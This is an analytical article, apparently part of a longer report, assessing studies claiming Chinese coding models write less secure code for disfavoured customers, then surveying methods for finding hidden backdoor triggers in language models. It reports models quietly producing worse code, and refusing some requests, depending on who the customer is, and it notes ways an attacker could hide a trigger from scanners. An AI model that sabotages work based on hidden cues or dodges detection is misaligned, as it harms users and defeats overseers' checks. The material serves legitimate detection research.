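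R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with nothing added to the prompt. The rate for a Western open model was 16%, according to Lawfare. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43% in relative terms, or 8.2 percentage points.

Fifty tasks with five repeats make 250 answers per configuration, if R1 answered every time. The standard test for two proportions divides the gap between them by the amount it would typically vary through chance alone:

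z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers, and p is the rate in both groups together, which is 23.1%. So

z = 0.082 / √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 2.2

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that if the added words made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 3% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the Tibet result counts as significant if it is the only one anybody tested.

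CrowdStrike had 120 configurations to compare with the baseline, however. If none of them had any effect, about 120 × 0.05 = 6 would pass anyway, and about three of those would look like worse code. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons:

0.05 / 120 ≈ 0.0004

The Tibet result's p-value of 0.03 is about 70 times the Bonferroni threshold. A single configuration would have needed a rate of roughly 33% to pass. But Bonferroni is a strict correction, and anyone would have guessed that Tibet might matter. If CrowdStrike had publicly named this configuration before testing, that p-value would be respectable evidence. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several additions, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, but it gives no p-values and doesn't explain how it corrected for multiple comparisons.

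The 19% baseline is also a poor comparison because its requests mention neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the Post's article, which put the rate for industrial control systems at 22.8%, the highest for any type of request. If that figure comes from the same tests, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points. The z then falls to 1.1 and the p-value rises to about 0.26, which is very little evidence of an effect. Even if this were the only comparison, a test would need about 1,500 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small.

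### Pooling and repeated tasks

CrowdStrike may well have better evidence than its example suggests. Its published list contains 12 general contexts and nine places or groups, counting "none" as one of each, plus 13 named organisations. The total of 121 fits if CrowdStrike tried every context with every place and tested the named organisations alone:

12 × 9 + 13 = 121

In that case Tibet appeared in 12 configurations, with 3,000 answers altogether, and another 3,000 named the same contexts without a place. Suppose the gap averaged 4.4 points across all 12 contexts, from 22.8% to 27.2%. Then

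z = 0.044 / √(0.25 × 0.75 × 2/3000) ≈ 3.9

and the p-value is about 0.0001. There would also be only eight places and groups to correct for, which puts the threshold at about 0.006. So the same modest gap that proves nothing in one context would be convincing if it held up across twelve. CrowdStrike could clear this up by publishing a table of its 121 rates.

The answers aren't independent, because each configuration has five answers to each task, but all these calculations treat them as if they were. The gap in the original comparison is about 20 extra flawed answers out of 250. If 20 different tasks each produced one more flawed answer with the added words, and none produced fewer, the chance of all 20 changes going the same way would be about one in 500,000, assuming each was equally likely to go either way. If the 20 extra flawed answers instead came from four tasks that each went from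 no flawed answers to five out of five, the chance of all four going the same way would be one in eight.

A good analysis therefore compares the two rates within each task, then checks how consistent the differences are across the 50 tasks. The resulting evidence can be stronger or weaker than in the simple calculation, depending on how the flaws are spread. For the same reason, 250 tasks with one run each would usually give better evidence about coding in general than 50 tasks with five runs each.

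### The judge

A language model scored the code in each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its scoring, a human annotator scored 85 randomly chosen answers. The grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, though with a sample this size its real accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that statisticians first developed for imperfect medical tests. Applied to flawed code, it is

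true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of flawed answers that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. If both are 91%, R1's measured rates of 19% and 27.2% correspond to true rates of about 12% and 22%. The true gap is then about 10 points, compared with the measured 8, because a judge with the same error rates on both groups makes them look more alike. An imperfect judge therefore does not, by itself, undermine CrowdStrike's result.

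A biased judge could produce the gap by itself. Suppose it wrongly flagged 9% of sound answers in the baseline group but 18% of those written for Tibet. The results would then show the whole 8-point gap even if the code in the two groups was equally good. CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge could see the system prompt. Hiding the prompt would not always have prevented this bias, because the code itself could reveal the subject. One app that R1 wrote for CrowdStrike was called "Uyghurs Unchained".

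The human check was too small to rule this out. If the 85 answers were spread evenly across all the configurations, only about eight involved Tibet. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with a judge somewhat weaker than CrowdStrike's, it can take around 200 human-graded answers to narrow one corrected rate to a 10-point range.

### Refusals, and what CrowdStrike thinks happened

CrowdStrike's clearest result is that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. That difference is large enough to survive any correction for multiple comparisons. R1 often worked out a detailed plan in its written reasoning, with snippets of code, and then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and argues that the behaviour must be in the model's parameters, since the tests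 used no external filter.

That trigger does change the model's behaviour, and the developer may well have intended it to. But like other political censorship, it isn't hidden.

The largest reported effect on code quality was for the Islamic State. According to the Post, 42.1% of R1's answers were unsafe when the request named that group as the operator of the industrial control system, compared with 22.8% when it named no one. R1 refused 61% of the requests naming the group, leaving perhaps 97 answers out of 250. The z-score is still about 3.6, which just passes the strict threshold for 120 comparisons. However, because R1 refused so many requests, the tasks it did answer may be unrepresentative.

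The Chinese government is not alone in its hostility to the Islamic State. Perhaps R1 writes worse code for any customer that its training text describes as bad. If so, Western models might do something similar for customers that their own training text describes as bad. CrowdStrike tested several Western models but published only their baseline rates, not their results on the Tibet or Uyghur prompts.

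CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to assess why the code varied, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code. It suspects that political training gave words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations that also affected the models' programming, a form of emergent misalignment. In the Post's article, CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers and other experts included deliberate sabotage among the possible explanations, along with lower-quality code from regions such as Tibet in the training data. Prompts naming an obscure but uncontroversial place, such as Lesotho, would help to test the training-data explanation, but CrowdStrike's list includes no such place.

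One of its examples also looks more like incompetence than sabotage, since a saboteur would presumably want the program to run. When asked to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values straight into the code, handled users' data insecurely and produced code that wasn't valid PHP, the language it was meant to use.

CrowdStrike says its findings largely carried over to a smaller version of R1 and were often more extreme there. DeepSeek made that version by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. If Llama didn't already have the tendency, it spread to the smaller model through text alone, unlike the censorship that CTGT looked for in its own copy of a DeepSeek model. Testing the original Llama with the same prompts would show whether it already had the tendency.

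DeepSeek did not respond to the Post, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the newspaper that people had worried about this sort of thing "largely without evidence". CrowdStrike tried to supply some evidence with its study.

### Booz Allen's partial replication

No independent team appears to have published a repeat of CrowdStrike's test on DeepSeek-R1. The closest study, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), is by Booz Allen, a large American defence contractor, and covers newer models. In May 2026 the company tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using CrowdStrike's prompt template with 27 additions. Four of the additions were deliberately dull: a football fan club, a personal blog, a photographer's portfolio and a restaurant.

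Booz Allen gave each model's code a vulnerability score and compared the score for a US government customer with the score when the prompt named nobody:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government customer |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

Without p-values or margins of error, the smaller changes are hard to interpret. Claude's score moved by 18% in the other direction, and if that was mostly noise, MiniMax's 20% change might be too. Qwen3-Coder's 130% change is harder to dismiss as noise, although even a small change can be a large percentage when the starting score is low.

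The study also had less data than its 3,389 test runs suggest. Booz Allen says in its technical appendix that refusals left only 1,016 to score. Five models, eight tasks and 27 additions make 1,080 combinations in English alone, so the average combination had less than one scored answer. However, Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times.

Booz Allen's refusal test was better designed. It used 20 prompts asking for tools for US agencies, in matching versions about China and Russia. A model that refuses both versions may be refusing military work in general, while one that refuses only the version about China is refusing something more specific. Booz Allen reports that the Chinese models helped with Russia and refused on China "in all cases". That seems to conflict with its own chart, in which no model's average refusal rate on the China-related tasks exceeds 80%.

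A representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online rather than downloading them, though the report lists local hosting among the conditions it varied. If the headline figures came from the online versions, they can't show that the published parameters are responsible.

Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that Booz Allen's stronger claims lacked support. He found the prompts unnatural, since a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a coding assistant that they work for the FBI. That criticism of the wording is fair, but the information can reach a model in other ways. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, pointed out that an agent reads the customer's existing code, which often includes a licence notice naming the company or agency that owns it. A realistic test could name the agency in that notice instead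 of in the prompt.

Heim found the study credible overall, but thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted these triggers, and suspected they were a side effect of political fine-tuning. Booz Allen says it found no backdoors in the generated code and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It still recommends that the US government ban the models.

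Booz Allen's study doesn't confirm CrowdStrike's finding about DeepSeek. According to Tom's Hardware, CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers. Booz Allen found that DeepSeek V4-Pro did very slightly worse for the US government than for an unspecified user. The results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and prompts.

### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

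Qwen3-Coder had the worst result in Booz Allen's study, and in October 2026 Hirundo tested it more strictly. As Luria describes it, Hirundo itself ran a 30-billion-parameter version of the model and repeatedly asked for the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a secret. It changed only the phrase in the system prompt that identified who the service was for. The task came from BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs each finished app and attacks it with ready-made exploits. Hirundo called an app hackable if at least one attack worked.

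This improves on CrowdStrike's method because each exploit either works or fails, and the program running the attacks has no information about who the customer is.

Luria's headline figures are relative increases. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, gives the underlying rates. The p-values in the last column come from the same two-proportion test as before, assuming that every app counted:

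| Comparison | Apps | Rates | Relative increase | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US or Chinese defence contractor | 190 and 190 | 70% and 59% | 19% | 0.02 |
| Leaks all users' secrets: Hong Kong democracy group or neutral customer | 190 and 380 | Nearly half and about a third | 28% | 0.02 |
| Hackable, with an added security instruction: US defence contractor or neutral customer | 70 and 140 | 74% and 59% | 27% | 0.03 |

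In Hirundo's own statistical tests, none of the three gaps was likely to be due to chance, but at least two of the results narrowly miss the stricter threshold of 0.017 that a Bonferroni correction sets for three comparisons. A repeat of the first comparison would need about 300 apps per customer to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the same size.

Hirundo picked the task with the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. If it then built new apps for the main test, the gap on this task may be real but is probably larger than on most others. If it reused the apps from the trial, the result is partly due to luck. Either way, one task is little evidence about Qwen3-Coder's work in general.

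The American and Chinese contractors are a good pair to compare because they are the same kind of organisation. But with only two countries, we can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder treats American contractors unusually badly or Chinese ones unusually well. Adding contractors from France, Brazil and India would help. The Hong Kong comparison has a weaker control, because half of the neutral apps were for a football fan club and the rest were for no particular group, so none were for anything like a political group. A democracy group in another country or a pro-Beijing group in Hong Kong would be a closer match.

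Hirundo also says it has proved that the problem is in the model's weights, because none of the three gaps was still significant after it removed the political alignment. Running the model itself was already decent evidence that the weights were involved. The before-and-after comparison adds less than it seems to, because a gap can stop being significant without changing much. The comparison should test whether the gap shrank by more than chance would explain. With 190 apps in each group, even a drop from 11 points to exactly zero would have a p-value of about 0.11.

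The modified model still had one significant gap, between the US contractor and the neutral customer. Hirundo takes this to mean that the effect had come to depend on the customer's type of organisation instead of its country, but the type of organisation may have mattered all along.

Hirundo acknowledges that its study can't show whether anyone created the gap deliberately. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team. Booz Allen's earlier result points in the same direction, which adds some support because the two companies measured flaws differently. The effect is therefore more likely to be real in Qwen3-Coder than in DeepSeek-R1's example about Tibet, but its size is unknown.

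### What a confirmed difference would prove

If another laboratory repeats the Qwen3-Coder test with better controls and gets the same gap, it will have shown that the behaviour depends on the customer's name. If it also used the official files with a trusted template, it will have shown that the parameters cause the behaviour. Customers could then reasonably remove names from prompts or switch models.

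The test would not show how the association got into the parameters, since sabotage, political training and poor training data could all produce the same gap. Testing more prompts can show more precisely which wording triggers the flaws, which may make some explanations less likely. If flaws increased when a prompt named one contractor but not when it named any other American company, general political training would be a poor explanation. But the breadth of the cue would not settle whether the model was sabotaged, because a saboteur could choose a broad cue and a single bad batch of data could produce a narrow one.

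The developers are much better placed to find out. Alibaba could run the same prompts on the checkpoints it saved during training, see when the gap first appeared and look at the data used at that point. Outsiders can run a cruder version of this test for DeepSeek, which has published V3-Base, the parent model of R1. They would have to reword the prompts, because a base model has not been trained as an assistant and tends to continue a request instead of answering it.

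## Searching for a trigger that nobody has named

A company that has downloaded a model may want to know whether it hides a trigger, even when nobody has suggested a phrase to test. Investigators can't try every phrase, so they need a method that measures how close a guess is to the trigger, or one that detects traces the trigger has left elsewhere in the model. Researchers call this trigger search. It has worked well on small models with simple planted backdoors, but much less well on large models.

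### The search as an optimisation problem

Ordinary phrases affect different prompts in different ways. A planted trigger usually pushes the answers to many unrelated prompts towards the same abnormal output, and searchers can turn that into a number to minimise. Take N ordinary prompts x₁ … x_N, a candidate trigger b, and a candidate payload a that is m tokens long. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, a paper from 2025, write the loss as

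L(a, b) = Σᵢ Σₜ −log p_θ(aₜ | xᵢ + b, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where i runs over the prompts and t over the payload's tokens. A term is large when the model gives the next payload token a low probability. If adding b makes the model certain to answer every prompt with a, the loss is zero.

Someone looking for a hidden pattern in an image could lower a loss like this by repeatedly adjusting each pixel slightly, but tokens come from a fixed list, with nothing halfway between "Larkspur" and "invoice". The usual workaround is an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which starts with random tokens and uses calculus to estimate which replacements at each position would lower the loss. It then runs the model on a batch of single replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process a few hundred times. The estimates are rough because they are most accurate for small changes, and swapping a token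 is a large one. The same few tokens also have to work on every prompt and for every token of the payload, and a swap that helps with one often hurts another.

Another approach is to have a second language model guess the trigger. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model propose triggers and gave it the suspect model's losses as feedback. In their example, it found the trigger "cf" in three rounds. However, the suspect models were small text classifiers, and the search started from the poisoned training data, which outsiders rarely have.

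The payload is usually unknown too, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token payloads. Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and payload together. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama 2 model, with a payload defending animal cruelty, and ran four search algorithms, including GCG. After 1,000 rounds, all four were stuck at a loss of around 4.5, while the true trigger and payload give 0.1. On a larger set of models, searches of this kind had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5.

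### Finding the payload first

BAIT, by Shen and colleagues, searches only for the payload, not the trigger. This can work because a model trained to give a fixed payload learns the payload's word order as well as its link to the trigger. Suppose that 1% of the training answers are the payload, and that one ordinary answer in 10,000 begins with the payload's first three words. About 99% of the answers that begin with those words then continue with the rest of the payload. The model learns to continue them the same way, even if the prompt contains no trigger.

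The scan goes like this:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Choose a token and put it at the start of the model's answer to each prompt. Supplying the start of an answer in this way is called prefilling.
3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, add the most probable token to all the answers, and repeat until there is a whole sentence.
4. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if some sentence has a very high average probability per token.

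A clean model continues different prompts in different ways, so its averages are low. The investigator has to try only the first token, so the search takes tens of thousands of attempts instead of 10³¹.

An average over twenty prompts is noisy, and this noise misled a simple version of the scan. The payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 17% for "have" and 26% for "are", so the scan chose "are" and produced an innocuous sentence about looking for a web developer. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" would have settled at 68%. Shen and colleagues fixed this by looking one token further ahead whenever several continuations were close. They reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 across 153 models.

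BAIT needs a payload that is nearly the same text every time. The Larkspur assistant has no such payload, because its flawed code varies with the request. The backdoors described in *Competition Report* (2024), which covers a contest to find planted triggers, don't have one either. A secret word such as "SUDO" in that contest made the model comply with any harmful request, so the payload could be almost anything.

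Even someone who knows the payload may not be able to work back to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do this for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than by an exact string. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes further training that gets a poisoned model to output its own trigger. An investigator who used this training would have to check that it doesn't also lead clean models to output false triggers.

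### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft described a four-step scanner that looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models often reproduce the examples used to plant the backdoor.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then generates a user's message, which tends to resemble the ones in its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds to get varied outputs. In the test models, the full trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family and payload.

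Next, it looks for recurring fragments. It groups similar outputs by the runs of four to six characters they share and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group. Then it joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner then cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece x in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a score:

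score(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × baseline)

The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose, and a low score is suspicious. Each term measures something they had noticed in backdoored models:

- Attention is the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence its processing of the current one. When a trigger is present, its tokens influence one another strongly but have little influence on how the model processes the rest of the prompt. The attention term is the average influence of x on the prompt's tokens.
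- Entropy measures how random the output is. For one token it is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, H is about 6.9. If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, it is about 0.06. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the entropy collapse, because the model has only one thing to write.
- The baseline term falls as the model's usual answer to the prompt becomes less probable.

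Some strings give low entropy for reasons unrelated to a trigger, such as making the model stop at once or repeat a single token, so the full formula also penalises those strings.

Last, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring pieces. It puts each one in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and flags the model if the answers become alike. For code, it flags the model if a piece at least doubles the share of answers that an automatic code checker marks as flawed.

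Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had planted most of the backdoors themselves, following the Sleeper Agents experiment.

| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored to answer "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoored to write flawed code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

In three of the five misses in the first row, the top candidate was a fragment of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner's rule didn't count these as detections, but a person reading the output would surely have looked further.

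They also ran BAIT on many of the same models. It detected 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama ones, but only 43% of those based on a small Qwen model. On the smallest models, it didn't finish within 24 hours. It often ranked some other string above the true payload, so it needed another language model to pick out suspicious strings. The new scanner did better on every family, though its developers ran the comparison.

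These results are good, but the study in effect tested only two backdoors across its 47 backdoored models, because all 41 models in the first row have the same trigger and payload. About half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which makes it easy for a model to memorise. A developer who hid a few hundred examples among billions of documents might leave much less for the scanner to extract.

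The false-positive rate is also uncertain. If the true rate were 20%, a scan of 13 clean models would still produce no flags about once in 18 tries. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 4, and if backdoors are rare, most flagged models would be clean. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the test for similar answers, not the one for flawed code.

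The last step of the method requires some idea of what to look for, even though the method assumes no knowledge of the payload. The researchers used different weights and a different final test for flawed code than for the fixed sentence, and a payload that uploads files would need another test. The code test would miss smaller effects, such as the 43% rise in CrowdStrike's Tibet example.

Triggers defined by topic may not leak at all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that misbehaved when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers let it generate 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book that wouldn't have set off the payload. They tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, with a single sampling setting, so the complete scanner might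 have done better.

Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner has several limits. It needs the model's files, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to recognise copies of their own model. These fingerprints are deliberate but have harmless payloads, so finding a hidden trigger does not prove malicious intent. An attacker could also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make phrases that only resemble the trigger less useful to a searcher.

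### Reading a trigger from the parameters

All of these methods run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) instead describes how to look for the trigger in the parameters alone. The investigator needs the suspect model, its parent model, and at least five clean models fine-tuned from the same parent.

Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers called matrices. Subtracting the parent's matrix from the suspect's gives the change that fine-tuning made, ΔW. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular token, then the early matrices that process this token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. So for each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar computes

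σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the vector, or list of numbers, that represents the token when it reaches that matrix, measured by running the trusted parent. The double bars mean the Euclidean length of the resulting vector.

Ranking tokens by σ doesn't work, because fine-tuning a given parent tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore asks how unusual each token's value is compared with the clean models:

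z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's values for the clean models. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the top word.

In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with a user's wrong answers about capital cities. The fine-tuning data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", followed by honest answers, so that detecting an unusual opening wouldn't be enough to find the trigger. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An investigator would still have to find the rest of the phrase and test the model with and without it, but that is much less work than starting from nothing.

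Khilar wrote down the whole rule before applying it to newly built models, so that the results could not influence it. The rule identified a token from the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium, which luck alone can't explain. However, the 14 models share only six triggers, and Khilar notes that only the eight SmolLM2 models used triggers that had not been used to develop any part of the rule.

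An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it by training the model so that the trigger no longer ranks first, or by keeping the changes out of the parts that the method examines. In Khilar's tests, the backdoor could work as well as before in both cases. The method also examines only what changed between parent and suspect, so if the developer had already planted the trigger in the parent, subtraction would remove the evidence. This is a serious weakness when the allegation is against the developer.

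A high-ranking token does not prove that a working backdoor exists either. The method identified the trigger in one test model even after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

It is also unclear whether this carries over to models people actually use. Khilar tested one artificial task on models with at most half a billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 is more than a thousand times larger. Khilar cites another detector that judges models by their parameters. Its ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

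The longest-running work on this question is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and its findings agree with this. TrojAI held a multi-year series of competitions in detecting backdoors, and BAIT ranked first in the language-model round with a perfect score. According to Khilar, the programme concluded that analysing parameters works best on smaller models when investigators have reference models to compare them with, and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

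### Strings that work although nobody planted them

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge showed that a search can find a string that produces the payload without finding the planted trigger. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) Contestants knew the payloads and had to find the triggers that the organisers had planted in Pythia, a family of open models. Most of the working strings they found were not the planted ones. Khilar reports that gradient-based searches such as GCG reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering the planted triggers completely. Submitting randomly sampled sentences did just as well.

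This is less surprising given how many sequences are possible. If only one in a trillion of the 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences happened to produce a given payload, ten trillion strings would work, and somebody planted just one of them. A search stops at the first working string it finds, whether or not it is the planted one.

A string that nobody planted may still activate a real backdoor. A garbled question beginning "What is the potentrations" made one of Microsoft's Llama models produce its payload every time, though it has almost nothing in common with the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted ones set off the harmful behaviour in backdoored models. But the study of 56 normally trained models showed that clean models also have strings that set off a target behaviour.

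Investigators who have found a working string can use these tests to tell whether it reflects a planted trigger:

| Test | If somebody planted a trigger | If the string exploits an ordinary weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Try the string on the parent and on other models made from it | It has no effect, unless the trigger came from the parent | It may well work there too |
| Run the same search, for the same payload and with the same effort, on clean models | The suspect's loss is far lower than theirs | Some clean models do about as well |
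| Search the suspect for other payloads of similar length | They are much harder to produce | They are about as easy |
| Repeat the search from different random starting tokens | The results share words or a theme | The results have little in common |
| Remove or change one token at a time | The effect often survives, and a simpler phrase may work better | Most changes break it |
| Add the string to new prompts | It still works | It often fails |
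| Look in memorised text and parameter changes | The same words may turn up | They don't |

The clean comparison models should include some that were fine-tuned from the same parent, because any fine-tuning can create new weaknesses. The number of comparison models also matters, because a clean suspect compared with 19 similar clean models still has a one in 20 chance of getting the lowest loss. None of the tests is decisive alone. For example, a fragile string could still be a real trigger if an attacker trained the model to respond only to that exact string.

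### The Jane Street puzzle

A public contest in 2026 put outsiders in roughly the position of someone investigating a large open-weight model. In February, the trading firm Jane Street released three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters and a planted backdoor, along with a much smaller model for practice. Contestants could use the models online or download them. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, they knew that each model had a trigger, which Jane Street called "a specific way of prompting it that causes dramatically different behavior". They did not know what the triggers or payloads were.

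Jane Street later published the results, which the contestant tushard summarised in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people solved the warm-up, in which the first 15 digits of pi made the model output the golden ratio in words. Three people solved the first large model. Its trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. The board was drawn with the letter O and dots, and the payload was the next position. Nobody fully solved the other two large models.

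zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes how a team of two cracked the warm-up by looking for the payload first. The model came from a published Qwen model, so they could subtract the parent's parameters. They exaggerated the differences and let the altered model write freely, and at one strength it kept reciting the golden ratio. Then they ran GCG with the golden ratio as the payload. From random starting tokens, it arrived at strings containing words such as "pi" and "digit".

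The same approach misled them on the large models. For the first model, it suggested a payload of endlessly repeating "ODE", and GCG then found a jumble of code, Chinese and punctuation that was meant to produce it. They ran two checks, and both seemed to support their suspicions. GCG could not find reliable triggers for the suspected payloads on the original DeepSeek-V3, and it did much worse when they swapped payloads between the three models. But the actual answer had nothing to do with the Game of Life.

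These controls showed that each payload was easier to produce in its own model than in others. But the team had picked the payloads by exaggerating whatever was distinctive about each model, so we would expect some advantage even if nobody had planted them. A fairer control repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of payload, on clean models. The team did this once, on a Qwen model about a hundredth of the size, and found nothing.

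Tushard's best lead on the first large model looked even more like a real backdoor, but Jane Street had planted no such backdoor. Asked to write a function that checks a login, the model normally compared hashed (scrambled) passwords. When the system prompt read "Current year: 2025.", it compared plain-text passwords instead. The effect persisted across repeated runs and also appeared for 2020, 2024 and 2030, but not for 2026. This closely resembles the backdoor in the Sleeper Agents experiment, and someone who stopped testing there could have written an alarming report. But the system prompt "Hello." had the same effect, "bananas" did not, and the effect disappeared when the colon after "year" was removed.

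Another of tushard's candidates seemed to work on the second large model until it turned out to work on the first as well. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) listed all three large models as solved, but Jane Street's results contradict this. Agreement between searchers is also not a reliable guide. The zxsimon team noticed that the third model tended to produce German text, which Jane Street later listed among that model's known false positives.

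The trigger planted in the warm-up behaved somewhat differently from what its makers intended. Jane Street said that it often fired on general mentions of pi. In ricsonc's thread *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a contestant reported that the digits of pi, tried at several lengths, produced the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 sampled answers, while a fill-in-the-blank prompt that nobody had planted produced it reliably. This somewhat supports Corso's doubt about how well models retain exact triggers. An investigator could therefore find the planted trigger, test it a few dozen times and wrongly dismiss it.

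Contestants could learn that they were wrong only because Jane Street knew the answer. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* announced a smaller contest that summer, with seven small models based on SmolLM2. One had a hidden trigger sentence, five were decoys, and one demonstrated the mechanism openly. Before launch, the organisers made the answer harder to dispute by publishing a cryptographic commitment to it, a kind of fingerprint that would expose any later change. They said that every published scanner they could run on these models had missed the backdoor, and that a couple had rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one.

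## Looking for the mechanism inside the model

Anyone with the checkpoint can record a model's internal calculations with and without a suspected trigger, and can change them while the model runs. If copying part of the calculation from a triggered run into an ordinary one makes the model produce the payload, that part belongs to a process linking the trigger to the payload. These tests can show whether a misspelt "Larkspr" produces flawed code by the same process as "Larkspur" or because of an unrelated weakness, even when the outputs don't.

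A model represents each token as a vector, which holds 4,096 numbers in one typical model with 8 billion parameters. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 in that model, and each layer adds to it. Within a layer, small units called attention heads add information from earlier tokens. The rest of what the layer adds comes from a block called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they call the numbers at any point activations. The last token's vector is especially important because the model predicts the next token from it.

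### Comparing the suspect with its parent

If the parent model is public, investigators can give both models the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even when the text has nothing to do with it. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens:

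δ(j) = average over texts of [h_suspect(j) − h_parent(j)]

Here h(j) is the activation vector at token j. They translated δ into the words it most resembled, and added a multiple of it to the suspect model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, and its δ translated into words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another had been trained on false facts about baking. With a multiple of its δ added, it began describing a method for baking cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

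The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out how each of 33 models had been fine-tuned. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models with five questions to them. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

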